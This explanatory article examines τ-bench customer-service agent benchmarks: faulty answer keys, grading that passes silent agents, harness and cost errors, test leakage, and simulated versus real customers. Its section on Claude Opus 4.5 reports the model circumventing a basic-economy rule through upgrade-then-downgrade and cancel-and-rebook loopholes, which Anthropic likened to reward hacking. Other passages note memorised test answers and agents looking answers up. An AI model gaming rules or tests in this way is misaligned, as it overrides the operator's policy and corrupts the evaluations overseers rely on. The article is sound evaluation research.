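The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the smaller GPT-4o mini, which showed a similar but weaker pattern. On airline tasks, GPT-4o mini's pass^5 rose from 2% to 6%, but its success rate fell from 23.6% to 20.8%. Current leading models pass far more of these tasks without such help, so this kind of forgetting probably explains fewer of their failures.

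### Checking each action before it happens

If wrong changes cause most of the damage, a company could have a second model inspect each action before the agent carries it out. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), by a team that includes some of the IRMA researchers, tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the agent and varied only the model that checked its work. The checker reads the conversation so far and the proposed action, then either accepts the action or sends it back with a reason so that the agent can revise it. The scores are averages over four domains: retail, airline, and two small sets of telecom and telehealth tasks from another benchmark.

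| Checker | Success rate | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Small checker trained for the job (4B) | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Larger checker trained for the job (8B) | 30.4% | 19.5% |

Adding GPT-4.1 as a checker made the agent much worse, even though GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than the agent. About 71% of the actions GPT-4.1 judged were correct, but it rejected roughly two thirds of those correct actions. The agent then revised actions that had been right, and the conversations grew longer.

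The trained checkers were much smaller models. Saeidi and colleagues trained them on 2,500 retail conversations in which other models had marked each action as valid or faulty and explained why. The 8B checker rejected only about 15% of correct actions. It didn't raise the average success rate, but it raised pass^4 from 11.5% to 19.5%. IRMA similarly made GPT-4o much more consistent but barely raised its average success rate. The figures are rough because the telecom and telehealth sets contain only 18 and 20 tasks but count as much as the larger domains.

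Saeidi and colleagues also ran IRMA with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Their own method beat IRMA by 3.0 points in airline success rate and 4.5 points in retail pass^4. The gains are modest, but the method's trained checkers are far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter helper models that IRMA used in this comparison.

Qwen3-32B passes about a third of these tasks, so the experiment can't show how much a checker would help an agent that already passes 80%. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for the checker to catch, and the checker might wrongly flag any of its correct actions. *SABER* (Cuadron et al.) proposes a safeguard that concentrates on write actions, which should reduce that risk.

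## Audits of the tasks and the grading

A failed τ-bench task counts against the agent even if the answer key is wrong. Sierra published the benchmark's tasks and code in 2024, which let outsiders check the tasks one by one. They found most of the serious faults in the airline domain.

### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every retail and airline task by hand and published a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified. They list errors in the answer keys for 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks.

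In one airline task, a customer named Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and Martin wants to do neither. The answer key nevertheless included a $150 travel certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

Another airline task involves three people travelling together who want to pay with several certificates. The policy allows one certificate per booking, so the agent has to cancel the shared reservation and book each person separately. The answer key had the right number of bookings but listed Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, so an agent could pass only by booking seats for two people who weren't travelling.

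Three of the retail answer keys included exchanging a product for itself. In one of these tasks, the customer wants the cheapest version available, and the policy allows exchanges only for a different option. An agent that found the cheapest version and ordered it failed.

Other keys were correct but left out equally good outcomes. In one task, a customer books a flight on which he can check three bags for free. The key included no bags, so an agent that added the free ones failed. Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the airline scripts and 53 of the retail scripts lacked detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and only one matches the key.

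The 26-task subset from Princeton HAL leaves out tasks with the same kinds of fault, as well as tasks that request an impossible action because they refer to dates already past. The subset's page links to the Amazon paper, and both exclude or correct exactly 24 tasks, so Princeton's list is probably the Amazon list rather than the result of a separate audit.

At least six of Amazon's 18 retail corrections make no difference to the grade, because they only change a lookup, remove a calculation or allow unrelated changes in either order, none of which affects the final database. One airline correction looks wrong. A customer named Raj Sanchez says that someone has already approved his cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the booking and leaves it alone, but in the corrected key, the agent cancels it. Under the policy, a customer's word is not grounds for cancellation.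 Unless the booking met one of the policy's actual conditions, the original task was a sensible test of whether an agent would believe an unsupported claim.

Sierra fixed its own tasks in τ³-bench. On its code page, it reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains and cites the Amazon paper as their basis. The fixes remove wrong actions from the answer keys, clarify vague scripts, and tell the customer what to do if a first choice is unavailable. In its launch post, Sierra also credits changes that users submitted, including several from Anthropic.

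### Scores before and after correction

Amazon and Anthropic each tested models on the original airline tasks and on a corrected version:

| Airline success rate | Tester | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Amazon | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | Amazon | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Amazon | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70% | 77.4% |
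| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% |

The two companies wrote different corrections and used different simulated customers, so the table can't rank all six models together. Within the Amazon test, GPT-5 went from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, its original six-point deficit to Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be chance, but its 34-point gain can't be. A plausible reason for the gain is that a model that strictly follows the policy loses the most points when the answer key contradicts it. In retail, where Cuadron and colleagues found fewer serious faults, the same three models gained 3 to 9 points.

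Some of the gain comes from easier tasks rather than fairer grading. Cuadron and colleagues also extended the customers' scripts, which gives the agent clearer answers. Anthropic wrote its corrections after watching its own model Opus 4.5 fail, and Opus 4.5 gained more than the company's two older models. Sierra adopted several of Anthropic's changes, which suggests that they were reasonable, but Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was correcting a test of its own product.

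When only the grading changes, scores may hardly rise. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded 800 saved airline conversations by four older agents using release 1.0.0 of Sierra's code, which substantively changed the criteria of 14 airline tasks. The verdict changed in 77 conversations, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and the agents' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. These conversations used the old scripts, so the large gains in the table are probably due partly to the clearer scripts and the stronger models.

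Faulty tasks can also mislead researchers about which improvements work. Cuadron and colleagues designed a safeguard that asks the customer to confirm each write action. With it, GPT-5's airline score rose by 17 points on the original tasks but by only 3 on the corrected ones, perhaps because the extra question let the customer clarify a vague request. The researchers describe the gains as consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but their results show this in only four of six comparisons.

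### Passing without doing the job

Some faults raise scores rather than lower them. The silent agent built by Zhu and colleagues passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), because in those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids and the records should not change.

The repairs haven't solved this problem. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the grading of 146 airline and banking tasks in a recent version of τ²-bench. They started from the correct solution to each task and generated several variants:

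- An empty attempt, which should fail.
- Near-misses, with one step removed or one value slightly wrong, which should also fail.
- Harmless variants, for instance with an extra lookup, which should pass.

The grading was right about every variant on 89 tasks. The empty attempt got full marks on 23 airline tasks, nearly half the domain, compared with 19 in the original version. Correcting an answer key can increase this number. For example, when Ethan Martin's certificate is removed from the answer key, the correct result becomes an unchanged database, so the empty attempt passes.

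On another 33 tasks, the grading rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses on these tasks, so an agent that skipped a required step had a roughly even chance of passing.

τ²-bench can also check whether the agent made particular tool calls, but the 23 airline tasks don't use that check. Turning it on would catch the silent agent, though it might also fail an agent that found the same information in another way. Requiring the agent to state why it refused would be closer to what a customer needs, but a program that searches for exact text can't judge that well.

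The grading accepted every harmless variant, but an extra lookup is a mild test because it doesn't change the records. This test can't show how the grading treats an agent that reaches a good result by a different route.

### Attempts that were never graded

Princeton's 2025 airline leaderboard ran the same models in two harnesses, a simple tool-calling one for τ-bench and one called Generalist that worked on several benchmarks. Liu compared them on the 41 tasks whose solution involves the database. Across the nine models that ran in both, Generalist scored 13 points lower, so its general-purpose design appears to reduce scores substantially.

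Generalist lost most of the missing points because it often didn't end conversations the way τ-bench requires. τ-bench grades an attempt only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop marker. Generalist often sent one closing message and shut down, and the customer usually didn't reply to that message with the marker. τ-bench graded only 51% of Generalist's attempts, compared with 98% for the tool-calling harness, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded attempts as failures.

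Liu replayed the saved tool calls from the ungraded attempts and graded them by the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the harnesses closed. The ungraded attempts explain much of the difference between o4-mini's two leaderboard scores, 56% and 18%. With its low and high reasoning settings pooled, regrading raised o4-mini's Generalist score from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for ordinary tool calling.

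The benchmark's lenient grading of inaction still inflates the gain in the corrected comparison. Most of the added passes were on tasks where the agent only had to leave the records unchanged. On tasks that required a write action, Generalist's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice when adding up costs. It lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when the real cost was $74.99. Other rows are correct, so the errors distort comparisons between models as well as the totals. The Princeton team reproduced Liu's findings and added warnings to its pages within five weeks, but it has not changed the published numbers.

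Sierra's tool for regrading old conversations produced an even larger error. It did not detect that the agents in four saved telecom runs had worked without a customer, and it replayed their actions without the phone's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the final result showed no sign of the error. Sierra now keeps results from versions 1 and 2.0 of its code on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

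### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and described how it had failed a version of the basic economy task. In the task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later, and the agent is supposed to refuse.

The policy lets every passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, and lets passengers in other cabins change their flights. Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight. The customer would pay more, but each step was within the written rules. The attempt was graded as a failure because the records changed.

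Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and there is a good case for that. The airline wrote both rules, the customer would pay the fare difference for a more flexible ticket, and a helpful human agent might well suggest the same thing. The audit notes by Cuadron and colleagues on another airline task even give upgrading to economy before changing the flight as the correct procedure, so the same idea counts as right in that task and wrong in this one.

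The technical account that Anthropic published with the model is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a loophole that leads to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". In some versions, the model planned to move the customer back down to a cheaper cabin after the change. The model also found that it could cancel the booking and make a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a "modification". When one customer had to travel after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning, and its sympathy apparently encouraged it to look for a way around the rule.

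On this reading, Opus 4.5 exploited a gap in the rules. An airline sells basic economy cheaply because the passenger gives up the right to change flights, and an agent that knows this shouldn't get around the restriction for anyone who sounds upset. Anthropic accepts that in other settings such behaviour could count as reward hacking, satisfying the wording of a goal in a way its author didn't intend.

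Letting the customer upgrade and stay in the higher cabin is fairly easy to defend. Moving the customer back down afterwards is not, because it leaves a changed basic economy ticket, which the airline had ruled out. The original grading marks both as failures, along with an agent that changes the flight without reading the policy.

Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change. A company could word its policy the same way, but only if it found the gap before its agent did. Anthropic also advised against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy. Its corrected version of the tasks deals with the loopholes.

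### How far the 2024 result survives

Faulty tasks limit the score that even a perfect agent can reach. If a benchmark has s sound tasks and f faulty ones, and a perfect agent passes a faulty task with probability q, its expected success rate is:

highest attainable score = (s + f × q) / (s + f)

Princeton's list has 26 sound tasks and 24 faulty ones, so an agent that passed every sound task and no faulty ones would score 52%. The limit is higher in practice, because some faults don't affect the grade and the customer sometimes happens to choose the outcome in the answer key. GPT-5.2 passed about 34% of its attempts at the faulty tasks, and an agent that matched that rate and passed every sound task would score 68%. Cuadron and colleagues put the limit at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail tasks. These limits don't apply to the versions that Sierra has since repaired,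 on which leading models score about 80% or more on the airline tasks.

The limit is lower still for repeated trials. Suppose a customer picks at random between two credit cards, and only one matches the answer key. A perfect agent would pass half of its single attempts but would pass eight in a row only 0.4% of the time. Its low pass^8 score would make the agent look inconsistent, although the vague script caused the failures.

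GPT-4o's 2024 average of 48.2% would not stay below 50% after correction. If its scores had risen only as much as those of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the model that gained least in the Amazon test, GPT-4o would have reached about 44% in airline and 64% in retail, an average of 54%. However, the tasks that reward inaction may have raised GPT-4o's original score.

The broader finding that GPT-4o failed often and unpredictably holds up well in retail. Its success rate of 61.2% was about 31 points below the attainable maximum, and when Yao and colleagues read 40 of its failed retail conversations, they blamed the agent for 36. The evidence of inconsistency, a pass^8 below 25%, also comes from retail. Even if all 53 vague retail scripts worked like the one for the customer with two cards, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of about 54%, more than twice GPT-4o's.

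The airline result is much weaker evidence. A silent agent scored 38% on the original tasks and a perfect one would have scored about 70%, so the scores of useful agents could differ by only about 32 points. GPT-4o's score of 35.2% shows that it often changed records it should have left alone, but not how much of an airline clerk's work it could do.

### Public and private tasks

On 8 December 2025, Princeton removed an agent called Few Shot from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. A few-shot agent has worked examples in its instructions, and this one's examples included tasks from the test. The examples came from a file in the official τ-bench code. According to the paper about the leaderboard, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the team found the leak through an automated search of the agents' transcripts after finishing the runs.

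The leaked examples didn't help every model. Of the nine models in Liu's analysis that ran both as Few Shot and in the ordinary tool-calling harness, five scored higher as Few Shot and four scored lower. GPT-4.1 went from 29% to 51%, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 38% to 22%. The harnesses may have differed in other ways, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the leak. Removing the agent was still right, because nobody can tell from a score how much of it came from seeing the answers.

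That leak was an accident, but public tasks also make it easy to train an agent on the test deliberately. Sierra's code page offers an interface for training agents on the tasks, with separate sets for training and testing. The default evaluation uses the complete set, so an agent trained on some of the tasks will be tested on them again unless the tester excludes them. Zhao and colleagues disclosed that they trained their agent on the original tasks, but a company that publishes only a score may not mention such training.

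Developers find it difficult to keep test material out of their training data, even when they try. Anthropic removes exact copies of test questions, documents that overlap heavily with a test, and files with marker strings that test authors add for this purpose. Some questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got through in reworded form. On one of them, Opus 4.5 made a mistake in its working and reached the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237, which it had presumably memorised.

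τ-bench's transcripts can also leak answers. To grade an attempt, the benchmark carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database, and Princeton's archive saved many of those actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 public airline transcripts. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the file showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who trained a model on these files would be training it on the correct answers. Princeton encrypts the archive, which may stop automated crawlers, but a determined developer could still read it because the decryption script on Princeton's website uses a fixed passphrase.

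A private test set closes most of these routes. If the tasks have never been online, a model can't have memorised them and a harness can't include them by mistake. Agents with internet access can't look them up either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that agents did so eight times on AssistantBench, a test of web research. The protection isn't complete, because testers who run the tasks through an AI company's service send that company the policy and the customer's messages, though not the answer key.

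Outsiders can't check a secret test. Because Sierra had published everything, Amazon could find the tasks with the wrong passengers, and Zhu and colleagues could find the tasks that reward an agent for saying nothing. If the same 50 airline tasks had been private, readers would have known only that the best agents failed about half of them, and would probably have blamed the agents.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist therefore recommends that benchmark designers both publish their data and code and guard against leaks. Designers can do both by writing a large set of tasks, publishing part of it for inspection and keeping the rest private. A model that does much better on the public part has probably been trained on it. A company choosing an agent can also write private tasks based on its policy and past requests. It should still run a silent agent on them and read every task that all the models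 fail, because its answer keys are at least as likely to contain errors as Sierra's were.

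## Simulated customers compared with real people

A τ-bench score may overstate or understate an agent's ability, depending on how the simulated customer differs from a real one. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested this by having people play the customer in τ-bench tasks.

### Why repeated attempts differ

Because Yao and colleagues ran the agent on its least random setting, most of the variation between attempts at a task starts with the simulated customer's wording. The customer might mention a budget in its first message on one attempt and in its third on the next. The agent then reads different text and may act differently, which makes the conversations diverge further. Pass^k therefore tests whether an agent can handle the different ways one model would phrase a request, which may vary less than the ways people would phrase it.

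In 2024 Yao and colleagues listed two weaknesses of the simulated customer besides its lack of information about the company's rules. Its script may contain typos or gaps, and the model playing the customer may calculate badly, forget things or stray from its instructions. They argued that agents have to cope with imperfect customers anyway.

That is a fair answer for a customer who doesn't know the rules. It works less well for a simulated customer that strays from its script, because τ-bench grades the agent against a fixed answer key. If the simulated passenger gives the wrong date, the agent fails for booking what the customer asked for. With a real passenger who changed her mind, the new date would be the correct one.

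### How often the simulated customer makes a mistake

For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer:

| | Conversations | Any customer error | Error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues credit telecom's lower rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

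With this simulated customer, even a perfect agent would pass only about 87% of airline attempts. If the serious retail errors occur at random, a perfect agent would pass all eight attempts on only 0.88^8 = 36% of tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 of below 25% seems less damning compared with 36%, although GPT-4 simulated the customer in that 2024 test and may have made more or fewer mistakes.

Yao and colleagues blamed the agent for 36 of the 40 failures they read, but later studies found a larger share of customer errors. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed retail conversations between GPT-4o and a simulated customer and blamed the customer for 18. The τ²-bench figures suggest a similar share, since GPT-4.1 failed about 26% of retail attempts and 12% of conversations contained a serious customer error. The results probably differ because the researchers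 used different standards for assigning blame. Yao and colleagues, for example, count it as the agent's failure when a customer approves the wrong lamp without checking it.

### Changing the model that plays the customer

GLM-4.5-Air's retail score changed by 24 points when Chang and colleagues changed only the customer. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks, once each. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the customer had followed its own instructions.

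| Model playing the customer | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Runs where the customer followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 45.4% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 45.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 44.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 91.2% | 84.0% | 76.3% | 43.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 83.3% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 43.8% | 75.9% |
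| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 41.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% | 45.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent passed 59% of the retail tasks with one customer and 89% with another. Its retail and airline scores were lowest when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer, and GPT-5.4-mini also played the customer throughout Thinkingbox. The customer may therefore have caused some of the failures that Guy counted against Claude Opus 5 and the other agents, though Thinkingbox uses different scripts.

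An agent can score higher with a simulated customer that breaks its instructions more often. Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions as the customer in almost 40% of runs, yet the agent did better with it than with Gemma-31B, which broke them in about 15%. This is because the most common fault, giving information too early, does the agent little harm. The script tells customers to wait until the agent asks for information, but in one telecom task Qwen3.6-35B gave its name and phone number in its first message. Jain and Sandhu counted 480 cases of this fault, which lowered the agent's success rate by about 4 points on average, compared with about 52 points for the 134 cases in which the customer abandoned or changed its goal.

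In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulated customer broke at least one instruction. When the customer volunteered information, a successful agent made about one fewer tool call, so its task was slightly easier than the scripted one. The true rate of customer errors is probably higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telecom runs where a mechanical check found that the customer had skipped a required step on the phone.

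### 451 people on the original tasks

None of this shows which simulated customer gives the same results as a real person. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer across all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with each of 31 models as the customer.

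The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction-following rather than to realism. One of the four sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

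The transcripts suggest why general-purpose models playing customers are easier to serve than people. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and chose PayPal for the refund. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

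The 14-point gap is the extreme case. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and real customers across the groups. The average was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, so its overall gap can't be larger than that. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average was 8.1 points, the same as the average gap between one batch of human participants and another.

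Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 out of 100 on the researchers' overall index of resemblance to people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 but had an average gap of 17.2 points. A model can apparently write like a customer and still give the agent an unrealistic success rate, or produce a realistic rate without writing much like a customer.

Participants also said whether the agent had completed their task, and they often disagreed with the grading. They called 70.6% of the graded failures successful, and a third of the graded passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the grading misses what customers care about. They are partly right, and some of the answer keys are also wrong. But participants can't see the rules or the database. A passenger who gets a refund the rules forbid will be satisfied, even though the airline has good reason to call it a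 failure.

### Which people?

Seshadri and colleagues studied fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They recruited about 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%.

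With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. With real people, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% on tasks it had passed in three of the five.

Chance may explain part of this pattern. Five runs are a small sample, so some of the tasks that failed all five did so by bad luck and would have done better on a second try with any customer. When the researchers reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. Luck could account for much of this change, because a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four even if politeness had no effect.

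The differences between groups of Americans are harder to dismiss:

| Participants | Success rate |
|---|---|
| White, mostly speaking Standard American English | 50.6% |
| Black, mostly speaking African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |

The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though the second group had only 22 people of that age. The agent used the right tool with wrong details in 39% of conversations with the second group and 25% of those with the first. The study can't show how much of the gap is due to dialect itself, because every participant in one group was White and every participant in the other was Black.

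The simulated success rate of 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. A benchmark with one kind of customer would not have shown this difference. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Giving the model a local name and city didn't reliably bring its results closer to those of real people. When it played a customer from Mumbai, the success rate was 55.6%, compared with 46.2% for real Indian participants.

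### Making the simulated customer more difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The average gap in success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. The share of the model's messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but it used even more dashes and expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

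He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, changed the model's internal state instead. Their test, τ-Trait, adds four traits to the customer: impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence. To find impatience inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, they collected four pairs of replies to the same prompts, one more impatient than the other. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and averaged the differences:

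impatience vector = average of (activations for the more impatient reply − activations for the less impatient reply)

During a conversation, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, and a larger multiple makes the customer more impatient. One simulated customer wrote, "I want to know why you're giving me the runaround." In the researchers' comparisons, this method produced more realistic traits than prompting did, and the traits lasted better over long conversations.

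τ-Trait covers the airline and retail domains as well as telecom and telehealth, the two small sets that Saeidi and colleagues also used to test their checkers. Agents' performance fell by between 4% and 20% on average, depending on the model. The largest drops in airline and retail were 46% for Kimi K2, 35% for GPT-4o and 17% for GLM-4.5, all models from 2024 or 2025.

The agents may not have caused all of these drops. Pushing a small model towards incoherence when it plays the customer could also make it leave out a detail that the answer key requires, and then no agent could pass. He and colleagues checked that the unmodified Llama model was a reasonable customer. With it, GPT-4o scored 55.0% in retail and 40.0% in airline, compared with 60.4% and 35.2% when GPT-4o played the customer. They compared methods on realism, control over intensity, stability and the ability to combine traits,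 but not on whether a confused customer still conveys its request.

### Customers that follow rules

For τ-Banking, by contrast, Sierra made the simulated customer more predictable. Each script contains if-then rules for the moments that decide the result. For example, if the agent asks for a shipping preference, the customer requests expedited shipping. If the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says one has turned up in a jacket pocket. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, generates the rest of the customer's replies.

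Reviewers found serious customer errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, about 2%, compared with 12% or 13% in the retail and airline conversations from τ²-bench. Some of the improvement may be due to the newer model. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the banking score also varied by less than 5 points across the seven customers, as it should if the rules are good. However, GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the banking tasks with every customer, so the score may have varied little because the agent struggled whichever customer it had.

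Making simulated customers follow rules makes them less realistic. Sierra acknowledges that its simulated customers don't vary in expertise, use colloquial language or write ambiguous, ungrammatical messages as people do. The rules also cover only situations that the task's author thought of. A low score with such a customer is good evidence that the agent can't do the task, because the customer rarely causes the failure, but a high score is weaker evidence that the agent could do it for a person who writes very short messages.

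It is also hard to check whether a simulated customer is good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults, such as stopping early or approving broken work, in simulated users working with agents on apps, games and other projects. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores even favoured the users who approved broken work. The researchers detected all ten with their own measures, but they had designed those measures in response to these gaps.

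### Which way the bias runs

In both studies with human participants, agents succeeded less often with people than with a typical general-purpose model playing the customer. The gap was about 5 points for Americans in the smaller study and up to 14 in the larger one. I therefore expect a τ-bench score to overstate an agent's success rate with real customers by several points, unless the model playing the customer is so weak that its own mistakes make many tasks fail.

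Agents can fail more often with people without making more mistakes, because people cause more of the failures themselves by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human participants. They blamed the customer alone for 28 of these and the agent alone for 11. For the 45 failures with simulated customers, the counts were 18 and 22. If those shares hold for all the failures, the agent alone was at fault in about 13% of conversations with people and 24% of those with simulated customers.

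Some of those mistakes come from the experiment, because a paid participant can misread an instruction to exchange a lamp, while a real customer knows which lamp they want. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations with poor role-play, which should have removed the worst cases, and they still found a gap. The experiments may also make the agent's job too easy, because real customers don't arrive with a neat summary of their request and all the relevant details.

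It is less clear whether simulated customers raise or lower pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task. Random customer errors lower it even for an agent that makes no mistakes, while the uniform, polite wording of a single model probably raises it.

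## Newer tests that leading models still often fail

The banking tasks that GPT-5.5 often failed are from τ-Banking, which Sierra released in March 2026. As of December 2026, the highest published score on it is still close to 50%. Agents get similar results on several tests of office work in which they operate business software, although the same agent can score above or below 50% depending on the scoring rule.

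### A bank with 698 documents

In the original τ-bench, the agent has the whole policy and a complete list of tools before the customer's first message. At Rho-Bank, the fictional bank in τ-Banking, the agent starts with a page or two of general instructions, 14 tools and a way to search 698 documents. The documents cover 21 kinds of product and total about 195,000 tokens. Some are leaflets about fees and interest rates, while others are internal procedures for staff. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The longest task requires 33 calls.

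Another 51 tools are hidden. Their names appear only in the documents, and each ends in a four-digit number that makes it practically impossible to guess. Even an agent that knows the customer needs to close an account has to find the document that names the tool, unlock the tool and then call it.

In one task, a customer named Yuki Nakamura wants to close her Platinum credit card because the annual fee is too high. Following the bank's procedure, the agent checks for disputes and pending replacement cards and finds an unpaid balance of $75, which Nakamura agrees to pay. The agent must then check whether the bank has tried to keep her as a customer in the past year and record her reason for leaving. Because she has held the card for more than two years, the agent must also offer to waive the fee for a year. She is scripted to accept the waiver but not to ask for it. An agent that closes the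 card without following the full procedure fails the task, even though Nakamura asked to close it.

The grade still depends on the final database, but the database now records more of the procedure. For example, the agent has to log each identity check with a tool. The instructions also warn against unlocking tools that the agent won't use, because this "causes issues in database logging", so an unneeded unlock may be enough to fail a task.

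Sierra checked the answer keys more carefully than in 2024. Two reviewers who hadn't written the task checked each key and its list of required documents, and worked through at least one solution by hand. Agents also rarely pass by doing nothing. Models without access to the documents passed at most 2.3% of attempts, whereas a silent agent passed 38% on the original airline tasks.

### The lost wallet

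Sierra's paper includes a shortened conversation in which GPT-5.2 plays both the agent and the customer. The customer, Liang Jinhai, may have lost a wallet with two debit cards, for a Bluest Account and a Light Green Account. The agent searches the documents and suggests freezing both cards, since the wallet might still turn up. After the customer gives an email address, date of birth and phone number, the agent logs the identity check, unlocks the tools it needs and freezes the cards. It also sees a Silver Rewards credit card on file and asks whether that was in the wallet too. The customer says it was, and the agent orders a replacement.

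The customer then reports that the wallet is definitely gone and asks the agent to cancel and replace both debit cards. The two accounts have different rules for this request. After more searching, the agent finds that Light Green is an entry-level account, so its holder must wait 48 hours after a card is closed before ordering a new one. The agent checks recent transactions on both accounts, unfreezes the cards, closes them as lost, and orders a new card for the Bluest Account only. When that card arrives, the customer asks for help activating it.

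No single step here is difficult, but the agent unlocks at least nine hidden tools. An agent that searched only once, when the customer first mentioned the wallet, would probably have learned how to freeze a card but not about the 48-hour wait. Sierra later found, across thousands of attempts, that the weakest agents searched at the start and relied on those results, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer brought up something new.

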